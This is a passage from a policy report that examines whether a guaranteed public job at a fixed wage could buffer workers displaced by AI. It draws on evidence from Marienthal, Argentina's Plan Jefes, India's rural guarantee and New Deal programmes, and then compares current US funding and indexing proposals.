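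### Whether guaranteed work keeps skills useful

Guaranteed jobs should preserve general habits such as punctuality, but displaced workers can also lack the skills that employers now want. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online vacancies to measure how the skills employers ask for had changed in each occupation. They attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the old occupation require skills that the displaced worker lacks, so she moves to a lower-paid occupation where she can still use the skills she has.

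A year of helping in a school would not teach Ruth to manage translation software, and if the job were full-time, it might delay her learning. Braxton and Taska suggest in a short summary, also called *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, that policy should perhaps encourage people to retrain while they are unemployed.

Tcherneva's plan offers part-time hours. Twenty hours a week at $25 an hour pays $500, more than California's maximum unemployment benefit, and leaves half the work week for a course. Ruth could also work as an interpreter for hospital patients, which would use her languages and teach her how a hospital runs. But placements like this require administrators to match jobs to people one at a time, and Murphy's doubts about whether local officials could do this apply most to specialists.

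Experience in one field doesn't always carry over to another. Goldman found that people who had spent less time in the job they lost recovered better, probably because their skills were less tied to one occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from manuals than knowledge gained through practice. If that is right, a guaranteed job helps most when it gives practice in an occupation that is still hiring, such as nursing assistance.

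### One wage or several

A government could narrow the pay gap by grading guaranteed wages according to skill. Suppose it offers $25 for basic work and $32 for qualified translators, which is 80 per cent of what Ruth used to earn. If the translation program has lowered the pay of the few remaining human checkers to $28, they would all earn more in the pool. Agencies would then have to pay $32 or have the program do the checking too.

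An offer of $32 would attract hardly any electricians who earn $45. A graded scheme therefore fills with workers from occupations where it pays above the market rate, just as the wool board's warehouses filled with the grades it had overpriced. AI makes this error more likely, because a grade based on past pay will be too high in occupations where demand has just fallen. If the government cut the translators' rate to match the market, that rate would soon be close to $25 anyway.

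It would also have many rates to watch. The database that Anthropic used to measure exposure lists around 800 occupations.

Paying different wages for different trades undermines the claim that the government never bids against private employers. With a single low wage, the claim is roughly true for workers who earn more than that wage, but low-paying firms would still have to match it. With 800 wages, the government would compete with private employers for workers in every trade where it set the wage too high.

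Tcherneva's version pays the going rate where one exists, which avoids guessing the right wage but gives up the fixed one. If private firms bid electricians up from $45 to $50 an hour, the government's offer rises to $50 too. An unlimited offer at market rates can't anchor wages because it moves with them. The government could keep the anchor by paying one wage for the open-ended offer and filling a limited number of skilled posts at market pay, as public agencies already do. Displaced professionals who didn't get those posts would still face the drop to $25.

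A single wage could also lead the scheme to take work from private programmers, whom it is meant to help. If a county could get laid-off programmers for $25 an hour, it might have them build software that it would otherwise have bought from a firm paying $50. Rules against replacing existing jobs would have to prevent this, but they would also keep some people in the pool from doing what they do best.

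### A minimum, and whom it helps most

Advocates would answer that the guaranteed wage is meant to set a minimum that anyone willing to work can earn, not to replace a professional salary. A programmer who turns the job down would be no worse off than without the guarantee, provided the government keeps her other support. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and considering policies that guarantee jobs. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) mentions making unemployment insurance generous enough to replace white-collar incomes, but notes that income support does not provide the purpose and social connection that people get from work.

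This argument is a good defence of the guarantee as social insurance but a weaker defence of it as a buffer stock, because even if it is right, many skilled workers would be outside the pool when employers wanted them back.

The offer is worth most to people with no salary to lose, such as a 23-year-old who has never been hired. $52,000 is not far below what recent American graduates typically earn. Young people also seem to find new work faster. According to Goldman, AI-displaced workers under 35 took about three weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while older ones took five weeks longer. Fortune (2026) reports the bank's view that recent graduates may be the best equipped to cope with displacement, but the bank's data leave out people who never got a first job.

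Older workers are more likely to stay in the guaranteed jobs. In the government survey, 73 per cent of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found work again, compared with 57 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. The pool might therefore work as a buffer for younger workers while accumulating people in their fifties, for whom the guaranteed wage would often be a large pay cut.

Even for the young, there is a risk that the guarantee's $25 an hour would draw them away from private jobs that start at $20 but teach a trade. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and similar arrangements to spread if AI removes entry-level jobs from more careers. A job guarantee could provide some of these training places, for instance by having junior programmers work on public software alongside experienced ones. The experienced programmers would mostly have to come from outside the pool, at market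 pay.

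## What job guarantee programmes have shown

No country has offered a job at a fixed wage to everyone who asks for one. Austria, Argentina, India and the United States have come close in some respects, and their programmes provide the best evidence on whether people take guaranteed jobs and whether they leave when private employers start hiring.

| Programme | Who could join | Pay | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
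| Marienthal, Austria, 2020–24 | Residents of one town who had been unemployed for at least nine months | About €1,500 a month | 112 people eligible |
| Plan Jefes, Argentina, from 2002 | Unemployed heads of household with children | 150 pesos a month, part-time | About 2 million at the peak |
| Rural guarantee, India, 2006–26 | Any rural household, for up to 100 days a year | A daily rate set by the government | About 76 million households in the busiest year |
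| Works Progress Administration, US, 1935–43 | Usually one member of a household on relief | $19 to $94 a month at first | About 3.3 million at the peak |
| Civilian Conservation Corps, US, 1933–42 | Mostly single young men from poor families | $30 a month plus board | About 500,000 at the peak |

### Marienthal

In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town near Vienna, who had been out of work for nine months or more. The pilot ran until March 2024. The town includes Marienthal, a former factory settlement whose unemployed families were the subject of a classic 1933 sociological study after its only large factory closed in the Depression. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design the scheme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

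Participants trained for about eight weeks. The service then encouraged private firms to hire them by covering all of the labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. Those who found no such job could work for a new social enterprise, which renovated furniture, maintained gardens, looked after children, helped older residents and planned a bike trail. Everyone earned at least the minimum that unions and employers had agreed for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, when the average wage in the town was €3,308. The training was compulsory for people on benefits. They could turn down the job without penalty, but nobody did.

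Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found work. The social enterprise employed 45, private firms hired 22 with a subsidy, and 13 found unsubsidised jobs.

Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, education, health and work history, and drew lots within each pair to decide who would start four months earlier. In February 2021 the early starters had jobs, while the others were only beginning their training. The early group had been employed for 53 per cent of the days since the programme began, compared with 6 per cent for the late group. Average monthly income was €1,280 in the early group and €888 in the late one.

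The early starters also reported higher wellbeing, more activity and more recognition from other people. Their physical health, anxiety and depression did not clearly improve. Only about 43 people answered these questions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on depression.

Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of several similar towns that had closely matched its unemployment for ten years, because drawing lots can't show whether guaranteed jobs took work away from other residents. Long-term unemployment there fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to that average, to less than 1 per cent of the working-age population. They repeated the comparison for 25 towns without a programme, and none had as large a fall.

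The evidence that total unemployment fell is weaker. The rate dropped by about one percentage point relative to the comparison, but about three in ten of the other towns did at least as well by chance. Kasy and Lehner report no sign that the guarantee destroyed ordinary jobs. Their method could have detected the loss of one ordinary job for every guaranteed job, which would have raised short-term unemployment from 3 to 4.5 per cent, but it might have missed the loss of one for every three guaranteed jobs.

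Newly unemployed residents found jobs faster than people in the comparison towns, despite concerns that they would stop looking for work as their ninth month approached. Kasy and Lehner had not planned this test in advance.

Few participants left the pilot for unsubsidised work. Over three and a half years, they spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in the comparison towns. Subsidised jobs account for 518 of the extra days, ordinary jobs for 29 and self-employment for 9, so the last two make up about 7 per cent of the gain. Kasy and Lehner had not expected many participants to move into ordinary jobs. Participants were about 45 on average and had been registered as unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years.

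The state spent €1,092 a month on each participant, €242 more than on a comparable person elsewhere. The extra cost was small because Austria already supports the long-term unemployed. Benefits cost €723 a month per person in the comparison towns and only €234 in Gramatneusiedl. An American scheme would save much less on benefits, because unemployment insurance there runs out sooner. Up to the end of 2022, the extra cost was higher, at €388 a month per participant, and each participant's income rose by €390. These costs are before deducting the payroll taxes and social insurance contributions the state got back, which Kasy and Lehner put at around 30 per cent of programme spending.

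The pilot partly answers Murphy's objection that officials could not keep inventing suitable work for whoever turned up. Staff found useful jobs for people who had health problems, could only work part-time or had their own project ideas. But a specialist contractor had to place only 112 people. Because of the nine-month wait, the scheme also did not hire people as they lost their jobs, which is when a buffer stock should start to fill.

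### Argentina's Plan Jefes

Argentina defaulted on its debt at the end of 2001 and soon abandoned the fixed exchange rate of one peso to the dollar. By May 2002, more than 21 per cent of the labour force was unemployed. The government had launched Plan Jefes ("unemployed heads of household") in April, which paid 150 pesos a month for at least four hours' work a day on community projects. Within about a year, 2 million people had joined, roughly one worker in eight.

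The programme grew very fast, but unemployment did not fall by as many people as had joined. The World Bank economists Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion compared participants with similar applicants who had not yet joined. They found that the programme drew as many people from outside the labour force as from unemployment. Many participants did not meet the official conditions, and many people who did were left out. The programme nevertheless reduced extreme poverty.

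The government officially closed registration for Plan Jefes in May 2002, so someone who lost a job a year later generally had no right to a place. Enrolment could therefore fall even if participants found it no easier to get private jobs.

The economy then grew by more than 8 per cent a year, about as strong a recovery as a buffer stock scheme could get. By 2007 enrolment was below a million. Some participants had found private work, but the economists Iturriza, Bedi and Sparrow found that participants were less likely to move into employment than applicants who had not got in. The difference was larger for women. One likely reason is that participants lost the 150 pesos if they took a formal job but could, in practice, keep it while working informally.

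The government also moved people out of the programme. It encouraged mothers to switch to a cash transfer that required no work but depended on their children's schooling and health checks, and it offered others a training allowance. The fall in enrolment therefore doesn't show how many people private employers hired. Tcherneva reports that the women preferred the jobs. She also writes that the programme ended too soon for anyone to study its long-term benefits.

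Argentina tested a frozen wage, which Mosler's labour standard would allow. The programme's payment stayed at 150 pesos a month while the legal minimum wage rose from 200 pesos a month in 2002 to 800 by the end of 2006. For someone working 20 hours a week, the payment came to about 1.70 pesos an hour. That was well above the full-time minimum of about 1 peso an hour in 2002, but less than half the minimum of 4 pesos an hour four years later.

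Consumer prices rose by about 41 per cent in 2002, when the peso collapsed, and by less than 4 per cent in 2003, when the pool was at its largest. This fits Mitchell's argument about firms with idle capacity. But inflation was back above 12 per cent in 2005, although the guaranteed wage hadn't changed. Advocates could fairly reply that a scheme closed to newcomers no longer set a wage floor for anyone outside it, but the frozen wage alone did not keep Argentine prices steady.

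### India's rural guarantee

India's guarantee ran for twenty years at a scale no other country has approached. Under the 2005 law, a rural household could ask for up to 100 days of unskilled manual work a year, such as digging ponds or building roads. If the state government did not provide work within 15 days, it owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. The central government paid all the wages, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*.

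India's rural job guarantee expanded quickly during the pandemic. It provided about 2.65 billion days of work in the year to March 2020 and 3.89 billion in the next, when millions of migrants had returned to their villages from the cities. The increase was equivalent to about 5 million full-time jobs. Two years later the total had fallen to about 2.9 billion. No other recent programme has behaved so much like a buffer stock, though some of the fall may reflect tighter budgets rather than better jobs elsewhere.

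The guarantee was never as open as the law implied. The average participating household received 38 to 52 days of work a year from 2008–09 onwards, and 43 in 2025–26, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). Business Today (2025) reports that only 7.6 per cent of households completed 100 days in 2024–25. Some households may have wanted fewer days, so these figures do not prove that officials turned people away. Better evidence comes from a national survey in 2009–10, in which about 45 per cent of rural households wanted work from the scheme and 44 per cent of those got none.

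Andhra Pradesh's programme suffered from rationing, late payment and theft. The state introduced biometric cards to pay workers more reliably, and agreed to let a lottery decide which areas got them first. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) uses this lottery to measure how a better-run guarantee affects the whole local economy. The experiment covered 157 sub-districts of about 60,000 people each, which were large enough for private wages and employment to respond.

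In the areas that got the cards first, participating households earned 14 per cent more and poverty fell by 26 per cent. The scheme itself provided 14 per cent of the extra income, and the rest came from private work, because both real wages and private employment rose. An earlier draft, *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, notes that the government did not spend more on the scheme to get these results.

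Employers hired more people even though wages rose. Muralidharan and colleagues think the main reason is that landowners had been holding wages down. A landowner who employs 10 people at 100 rupees a day, for example, might have to pay everyone 110 to attract two more. The daily wage bill would rise from 1,000 to 1,320 rupees, or 160 for each extra worker. If each is worth only 140 to the landowner, they aren't hired. Once the guarantee gives everyone a reason to refuse less than 110, the landowner has to pay that anyway, so each extra worker costs only 110 and is worth hiring.

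The evidence fits this explanation. Workers held out for higher pay, the returns to owning land fell, and employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land. Muralidharan and colleagues also found that the number of businesses outside farming grew, probably because people had more to spend.

This result weakens the argument that a guaranteed wage must destroy private jobs, at least where employers have that much power. It is less reassuring about wage inflation, because a credible offer of work pushed up private pay. Most of the benefit came through people using the offer to get better terms elsewhere, which does not support the idea that the guarantee simply stores spare workers until employers want them. This is closer to Tcherneva's case than to Mitchell's.

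### India's new law

Parliament replaced the scheme in December 2025, and the new law took effect on 1 July 2026. *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (India Code, 2025) increases the entitlement to 125 days a year and requires states to stop work for 60 days during sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find labour. A buffer stock designer would expect workers to leave for better pay in those weeks without the programme having to close.

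The law caps what the central government has to pay, but not total spending. Each year the central government allocates a sum to every state. Within that sum, it pays 60 per cent of the cost in most states and the state pays 40. The state pays any cost above that sum. According to The Wire (2026), draft rules would divide the money using a formula that India already uses to share tax revenue. The formula includes population, forest cover and economic output, none of which rises when more people ask for work. The central government can relax the rules after a disaster.

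In the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), the government defended the change by arguing that paying for whatever work people demanded made budgets unpredictable, that states would prevent more misuse if they shared the cost, and that the legal right to work or an allowance remained. But that guarantee now depends mainly on state governments, which can't create money. India still has a price rule on paper, but the central government, the only one that could always afford it, has moved to a quantity rule.

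The change also alters what a state gains by hiring someone. The table uses the average wage of 283 rupees a day and leaves out materials. The allowance is the legal minimum, which is a quarter of the wage for the first 30 days and half after that.

| Cost to the state government of one applicant for one day (rupees) | Old law | New law, within the allocation | New law, above the allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
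| Provide work | 0 | 113 | 283 |
| Refuse and pay the allowance, first 30 days | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Refuse and pay the allowance, later days | 142 | 142 | 142 |

Under the old law, a state saved money by providing work, although this incentive was weaker than the table suggests because states seldom paid the allowance. Under the new law, a state can save money by refusing work when a slump pushes applications above the allocation.

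Workers' groups say the allocations are far too small. They calculated that central money would pay for between 14 and 42 days of work per active household in the states they examined (Down To Earth, 2026). These numbers apparently leave out the 40 per cent that the states contribute. With it, Haryana's budget would cover about 23 days instead of 14, and Andhra Pradesh's about 71 instead of 42. Andhra Pradesh could then provide what the average household used to get, but Haryana would fall well short.

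An investment firm estimates that state spending on the guarantee will quadruple this financial year, to 353 billion rupees (Sangeetha G, 2026, *States' Fiscal Burden Set to Rise 4-Fold To 35,300 Crore*).

The first months under the new law are hard to interpret. Workdays fell to 77 million in July, from 153 million a year earlier, according to Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam newspaper. Government officials quoted by Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) blamed the sowing pause, the changeover and lower migration. Work had also been falling before the new law began, and the April–June quarter was the weakest in 12 years. By 24 September the new scheme had provided 317 million days of work, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). That implies a daily pace in August and September about three-quarters higher than in July, so some of the July fall was probably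 temporary. The next drought or recession will test the cap more fully.

### The New Deal

The American programmes of the 1930s are the best evidence that a rich country can hire millions of people quickly. The Civil Works Administration put about 4 million people to work within roughly two months in the winter of 1933–34, and closed in the spring. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), which followed in 1935, employed about 3.3 million at its peak in late 1938.

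The Works Progress Administration was not a job guarantee, because Congress gave it a fixed sum each year, local officials had to certify that applicants were poor, and usually only one person per household could join. Even at its peak, it employed only about a third of the unemployed. Monthly pay ranged from $19 for labourers in the rural South to $94 for professionals in northern cities.

In 1939 Congress tried to shrink the Works Progress Administration (WPA) by ordering it to dismiss most people who had worked for it continuously for 18 months. More than 700,000 lost their jobs that summer. A government survey found that only about one in eight had private jobs a few months later. Their recent work experience did little to help them find work when employers weren't hiring.

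Two years later employers were hiring. Enrolment dropped to about a million by the end of 1941, and the war soon emptied the programme. Workers left it more completely than any of the other programmes, but they did so because the federal government was spending more than 40 per cent of GDP on a world war. Still, the speed of their exit suggests that years on public projects had not made most of them unemployable.

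The Civilian Conservation Corps offers the best evidence of how a public jobs programme affects participants' lives. Young men lived in its camps, planted trees, built trails and flood defences, and sent most of their $30 monthly pay to their families. The economist Anna Aizer and her colleagues linked enrolment records to census, army, Social Security and death records. Men who served longer grew taller, lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes, but in the first years after leaving they were no more likely to be employed and their wages were no higher.

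*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence by Google DeepMind researchers, also notes that the Corps did not raise wages or employment in the short run. It cites a similar pattern in a randomised trial of Job Corps, the later federal training programme for young people.

The long-run gains, which a follow-up of two or three years would have missed, are encouraging for young people whom firms have stopped hiring. But the study compares men who stayed longer with men who left sooner. Some men left because they found jobs, which would hide a benefit of the Corps, while others deserted or fell ill, which would exaggerate it. Food, medical care and outdoor life may explain much of the effect on lifespan, and a modern guaranteed job that people commute to would not provide these.

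### Untested conditions

None of these programmes has had to absorb many skilled office workers. India's programme offers only manual labour, and Marienthal's participants had mostly been out of steady work for years. The WPA did hire writers, musicians and clerks, and from 1938 it paid several hundred unemployed New Yorkers to calculate mathematical tables by hand. That work was useful and needed little equipment, but electronic computers took it over within about two decades. A government planning similar jobs for people like Ruth would have to ask how soon software could do them.

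These programmes have also not been tested during a lasting fall in demand for labour. Argentina's recovery and the war ended the two largest slumps. Marienthal comes closest, because private employers had shown little interest in its participants for years, and the pool of participants hardly shrank. But Austria as a whole still had plenty of jobs.

No rich country has offered a job to everyone at a modest fixed wage, but the Gulf states have offered their citizens jobs on more generous terms. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Chan and colleagues conclude that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing, but that citizens come to expect more pay than private firms offer and may depend on the state. Oil paid for these jobs, and they were not meant as a buffer, but they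 show the risk of offering terms as generous as Tcherneva's.

The effect on national inflation is the hardest to test on a small scale. Even if every eligible person in Gramatneusiedl had gained €390 a month, the monthly total would have been less than €44,000, which is about the pay of 13 average workers in the town and too little to affect Austrian prices. The Andhra Pradesh study covered millions of people, but traders could bring in goods from neighbouring areas, which limits how far local prices can rise. The local pilots proposed in the US Congress would have the same problem. They could show who takes the jobs, how long people stay and whether local employers raise pay, but not whether a guarantee for the whole country would steady prices.

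## Which variable to hold steady: jobs, wages, incomes or prices

The grain board in the earlier example kept the price at $100 a tonne, which made growers' incomes less steady. Growers earned $11,000 from the 110-tonne harvest and $9,000 from the 90-tonne one. Without the board, the price would have been $90 in the good year and $110 in the bad one, and they would have earned $9,900 both times. Every buffer fixes one variable by letting others move, though the effect on incomes would differ in a market where buyers respond more to price.

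A job guarantee fixes an hourly wage and lets the number of people in the pool vary. A government worried about AI might care more about total employment, household income, the labour share or the price level.

### What a guaranteed wage leaves free

The guarantee holds total employment steady because the government hires anyone who asks, but it does not stop ordinary jobs from being replaced by guaranteed ones.

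A government could also keep people in work by shortening the working week. Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, describes an employer who needs 4,000 hours of work a week and can get them from 100 people working 40 hours or 125 people working 32. An American employer would have to provide health insurance for 25 more people, which is a reason to refuse the shorter week. At $30 an hour, each worker's weekly pay would also drop from $1,200 to $960 unless the hourly rate rose to $37.50.

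A wage floor is also a poor guide to household income. If a guaranteed job pays $1,000 for a 40-hour week, a couple who each lost a translation job paying $1,600 a week go from $3,200 to $2,000. A single parent who can manage 20 hours gets $500, and a man who looks after his mother all day gets nothing.

The value of the income depends on other prices. Sperling gives the example of a family that earns $80,000 and pays $20,000 for childcare. Capping the cost at 7 per cent of income would save them about $14,000, as much as a raise of nearly $7 an hour for one full-time earner. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) thinks health insurance is the biggest obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed in the United States, because people who lose their jobs must pay their old employer's share of the premium as well as their own. A guaranteed job with health cover would solve that problem, unlike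 a cash benefit of the same size.

### Everyone in work, and a shrinking share

Labour's share of national income can collapse while a job guarantee works as its designers promised. In a hypothetical country, 100 workers earn an average of $1,200 a week and national income is $200,000 a week, so workers receive 60 per cent. The guaranteed wage is $600 a week, and nobody needs it yet.

AI then doubles national income to $400,000 while prices stay the same. Forty workers lose their jobs and join the pool, and the other 60 still earn $1,200. Everyone has a job and nobody earns less than $600, but total pay is now $96,000, or 24 per cent of national income. The owners of the machines receive $304,000, up from $80,000. A tax of 8 per cent on their income would pay the wages of the whole pool.

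Displacement explains only a small part of the fall. If all 100 workers had kept their old jobs at their old pay, they would have received $120,000, or 30 per cent of output. So 30 of the 36 lost percentage points result from pay staying flat while output doubled, and finding work for the displaced can't recover those.

To restore the 60 per cent share through the guaranteed wage alone, the government would have to raise that wage from $600 to $2,400, twice what the remaining private employees earn. Every private employer would have to match it, so it would become the standard wage for the whole country.

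The labour share matters less if workers also own the machines. Splitting the owners' $304,000 evenly among the 100 workers would give each $3,040 a week on top of their pay. But Sperling reports that the richest tenth of American households hold 87 per cent of stock market wealth.

### Indexing the guaranteed wage

A government could index the guaranteed wage so that people in the pool don't fall behind. Starting from a wage of $25, the table shows the first change that each indexing rule would produce in response to three separate events.

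| Rule for the guaranteed wage | An energy shortage raises prices by 10% | A boom raises private pay by 10% | AI raises output per head by 10%, and pay doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Tied to prices | $27.50 | $25 | $25 |
| Tied to average pay | $25 | $27.50 | $25 |
| Tied to real GDP per head | $25 | $25 | $27.50 |

Tying the wage to prices protects people in the pool from the energy shortage, but the higher wage then raises prices again, by an amount that depends on how many other workers also get a raise. If only a tenth of all pay rises with it, as in the earlier calculation for the British plan, and wages are 60 per cent of firms' costs, the original 10 per cent shock ends up as 10.6 per cent. If all pay rises with it, each round of price rises is 60 per cent as large as the one before (10, 6, 3.6 and so on), and prices end up 25 per cent higher. If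 the suppliers of machines and materials also raise their prices at the same rate, the rounds don't shrink, and only a cut in demand will stop them.

Automation makes this rule safer by reducing the share of wages in costs. If wages are 20 per cent of costs, successive rounds of price and pay rises shrink quickly, and prices end up 12.5 per cent higher even if all pay rises with them.

Tying the guaranteed wage to average pay removes the anchor, because the guaranteed wage then follows the private wages it was supposed to restrain. Its one advantage for a buffer stock is that the gap between guaranteed and private pay stays the same, so people in the pool always have the same financial incentive to leave.

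AI also makes average pay hard to define. Suppose a rule sets the guaranteed wage at half of average pay, in a country where 40 workers earn $35 an hour and 60 earn $60. The average is $50, so the guaranteed wage is $25. If AI eliminates the 40 lower-paid jobs and those workers join the pool, the average for ordinary jobs rises to $60 and the guaranteed wage to $30, although nobody in an ordinary job has had a raise. If the average includes the pool, it falls to $45 and the guaranteed wage to $22.50.

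GDP per head is the only index of the three that gives people in the pool a share of AI's gains when other pay stands still. In the country where national income doubled, it would double the guaranteed wage to $1,200, the same as ordinary workers earn, so private employers would have to raise pay. If they again paid twice the guaranteed wage, or $2,400, workers would receive 48 per cent of national income instead of 24. Firms could do this without raising prices if output per worker had risen as much as pay, though owners could also protect their profits by raising prices.

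Tying the guaranteed wage to output changes what the guarantee anchors. Under Mosler's labour standard, a dollar always buys the same amount of work. If the wage rises with output, a dollar buys less work each year but roughly the same goods. The index has to use real GDP, because nominal GDP includes inflation, which would feed back into the wage. Even with real GDP, the wage would fall in a slump. American output per head fell by about 4 per cent between 2007 and 2009, when the pool would have been largest.

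A simpler rule is to raise the wage by a fixed percentage each year, announced in advance. At 2 per cent, a $25 wage becomes about $30.50 after ten years, whatever happens to prices. The anchor then rises at a known rate, and people in the pool lose purchasing power only when inflation stays above 2 per cent.

### Plans that pay for jobs

Brookings complained in June 2026 that the rush of AI proposals had produced "a soup, not a plan". Sorting the proposals by what each would hold steady clears up much of the confusion.

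The proposal closest to a job guarantee as MMT economists understand it is a resolution that Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts reintroduced in September. It calls for an enforceable legal right to a job for every adult who wants one, at $25 an hour with health care and union protections. According to *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), from Pressley's office, the federal government would pay for the jobs and local bodies would run them with community groups. The offer would be permanent so that it would support consumer spending in recessions.

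Pressley would therefore fix the number of people in work and the wage floor, and let the federal budget vary. But the median American employee earned about $24 an hour in 2024, so this floor would sit near the middle of the pay scale. Pressley wants it to push low-wage employers to pay more. That would help many workers whom AI has not affected, but it would also cause a much larger one-time rise in prices than a guarantee near the minimum wage. The resolution only sets out a position, and Congress would still have to pass a law to create and fund the programme.

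Tom Steyer, a billionaire climate activist who ran for governor of California, proposed a narrower guarantee. His campaign's *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026) promised a "good-paying job" with benefits to every Californian "impacted by AI". The work would include upgrading the electrical grid, building housing and clearing vegetation to prevent wildfires. Steyer named no wage, so the plan fixed neither a wage floor nor an income. Ruth would have qualified, but Tom, who lost his job when house-building slumped, would not.

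Steyer would have asked voters to approve a token tax, described as a fraction of a cent for every unit of data. The fraction would have to be tiny, because a tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million tokens, and AI companies usually charge no more than tens of dollars per million. The money would have gone into a state wealth fund, with part of it set aside for the jobs. A state can't create money to cover a shortfall, so the number of jobs would have depended on how much AI companies sold in California and how easily firms could run their AI elsewhere.

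Voters never got to decide on Steyer's job guarantee. He came third in the June primary, according to Nieves (2026), in *Steyer’s exit from California governor’s race could spell bad news*. Fox News reported that he had spent more than $200 million of his own money. His loss is weak evidence of how popular guaranteed jobs are, because they were one item in a long platform.

In August, Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a federal version of the same idea. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever comes to more. The rates start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue, and rise when unemployment exceeds 5 per cent. A new Work Protection Administration would spend the money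 on grants to states, cities, unions and nonprofits that create jobs.

Under the bill, as summarised in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the jobs must offer at least 30 hours a week, pay at least the applicable minimum wage, and come with good health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Organisations would compete for the grants, so nobody would have a right to a job. The bill fixes a tax rate and lets the number of jobs vary, which makes it a quantity rule with a budget that grows in bad times.

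The budget would start small. If the taxed companies sell $200 billion of AI services a year, a 3 per cent tax would raise $6 billion. That would fund 80,000 jobs at $75,000 each, Sperling's figure for a well-paid public job including associated costs. Funding a million jobs would take a 37.5 per cent tax on the same sales.

In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar argues for taxing AI rather than company profits because AI use "would grow as unemployment grows", so the money would arrive when people need it. Revenue would rise with unemployment, but it may not cover the cost of the jobs. The program that replaced Ruth costs her agency $2 for each hour of work it saves. A 3 per cent tax on that raises 6 cents, while an hour in a guaranteed job costs $25 in wages alone, so the program would have to replace more than 400 hours of translation to pay for one hour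 of guaranteed work. Casar's office also hopes the tax will offset the tax advantage that firms now get from automating, but 6 cents an hour wouldn't persuade any agency to keep its translators.

The bill's trigger also has a flaw. It raises the tax when unemployment rises, but people the programme hires are no longer unemployed, so hiring them would reduce the programme's funding. Suppose each percentage point of unemployment above 5 raises enough money to employ half a per cent of the labour force. If AI on its own would push unemployment to 10 per cent, unemployment would settle at about 8.3 per cent, with 1.7 per cent of the labour force in the new jobs. The programme could never bring unemployment back to 5 per cent, because the extra money disappears at that level. A trigger that counted people in the programme as well as the unemployed would stop hiring from reducing the funding.

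### Plans that replace income

Insurance holds a worker's income near its old level for a limited time. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan, proposes this kind of insurance for AI's disruption of the labour market. The think tank Third Way wants a national minimum for unemployment benefits, payments that last longer when layoffs spike, and federal wage insurance for people who have to take a worse job.

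Insurance that replaced half of Ruth's old pay would give her $800 a week. That is less than she would earn in a guaranteed job at $25 an hour, but she would have her days free to retrain. Edwards suggests letting people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, and would begin by reviving and expanding AmeriCorps, the federal service programme.

It is hard to know how long the insurance should last. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) addresses this with two schemes. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Everyone would also get a small cash payment, the Digital Dividend, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If AI causes only a burst of unemployment, the first scheme would provide most of the support. If jobs become permanently scarce, the government would raise the dividend until it is large enough to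 live on.

Marinescu would therefore switch, as the evidence came in, from stabilising workers' past incomes to guaranteeing everybody a minimum income. Employment and wages could move freely. Starting with a small dividend would put the payment system in place before the government needs it, avoiding the delays of setting up a new programme in a crisis. But Congress would have to vote for each increase needed to turn the dividend into an income guarantee, and taxpayers would resist more as the sums grew.

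In the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the aim also changes as conditions worsen. With unemployment around 5 per cent, the company would give Americans investment accounts and offer wage insurance, which subsidises the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. It notes that wage insurance has worked better in American studies than in Canadian and German ones. At around 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and pay for the basic needs of people who had exhausted it or had never found a first job. Those who took work in care, education or other understaffed fields would get more, which is the closest the framework comes to a job guarantee.

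If unemployment passed all historical peaks, benefits would move towards one common floor, since it is hard to defend paying people in proportion to jobs that disappeared years ago. For example, insurance at half pay gives $800 a week to a worker who used to earn $1,600 and $300 to a cook who earned $600. Under a common floor, both might get $500.

Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a short shock could do harm in a lasting one by strengthening a link between jobs and income that society may later need to loosen. It doesn't apply this warning to a job guarantee, but the objection applies directly to one. Anthropic's framework is vaguest about who pays in the worst case, where the sums are largest. It accepts that AI companies should contribute and lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possibilities, but endorses none of them for that case.

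A job guarantee would also make the framework's main gauge, the unemployment rate, misleading. Everyone in the pool counts as employed, so unemployment could stay at 4 per cent while millions of people moved from ordinary jobs to guaranteed ones. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and the labour share, but with a guarantee in place, the size of the pool and how long people stay in it would be more useful than either.

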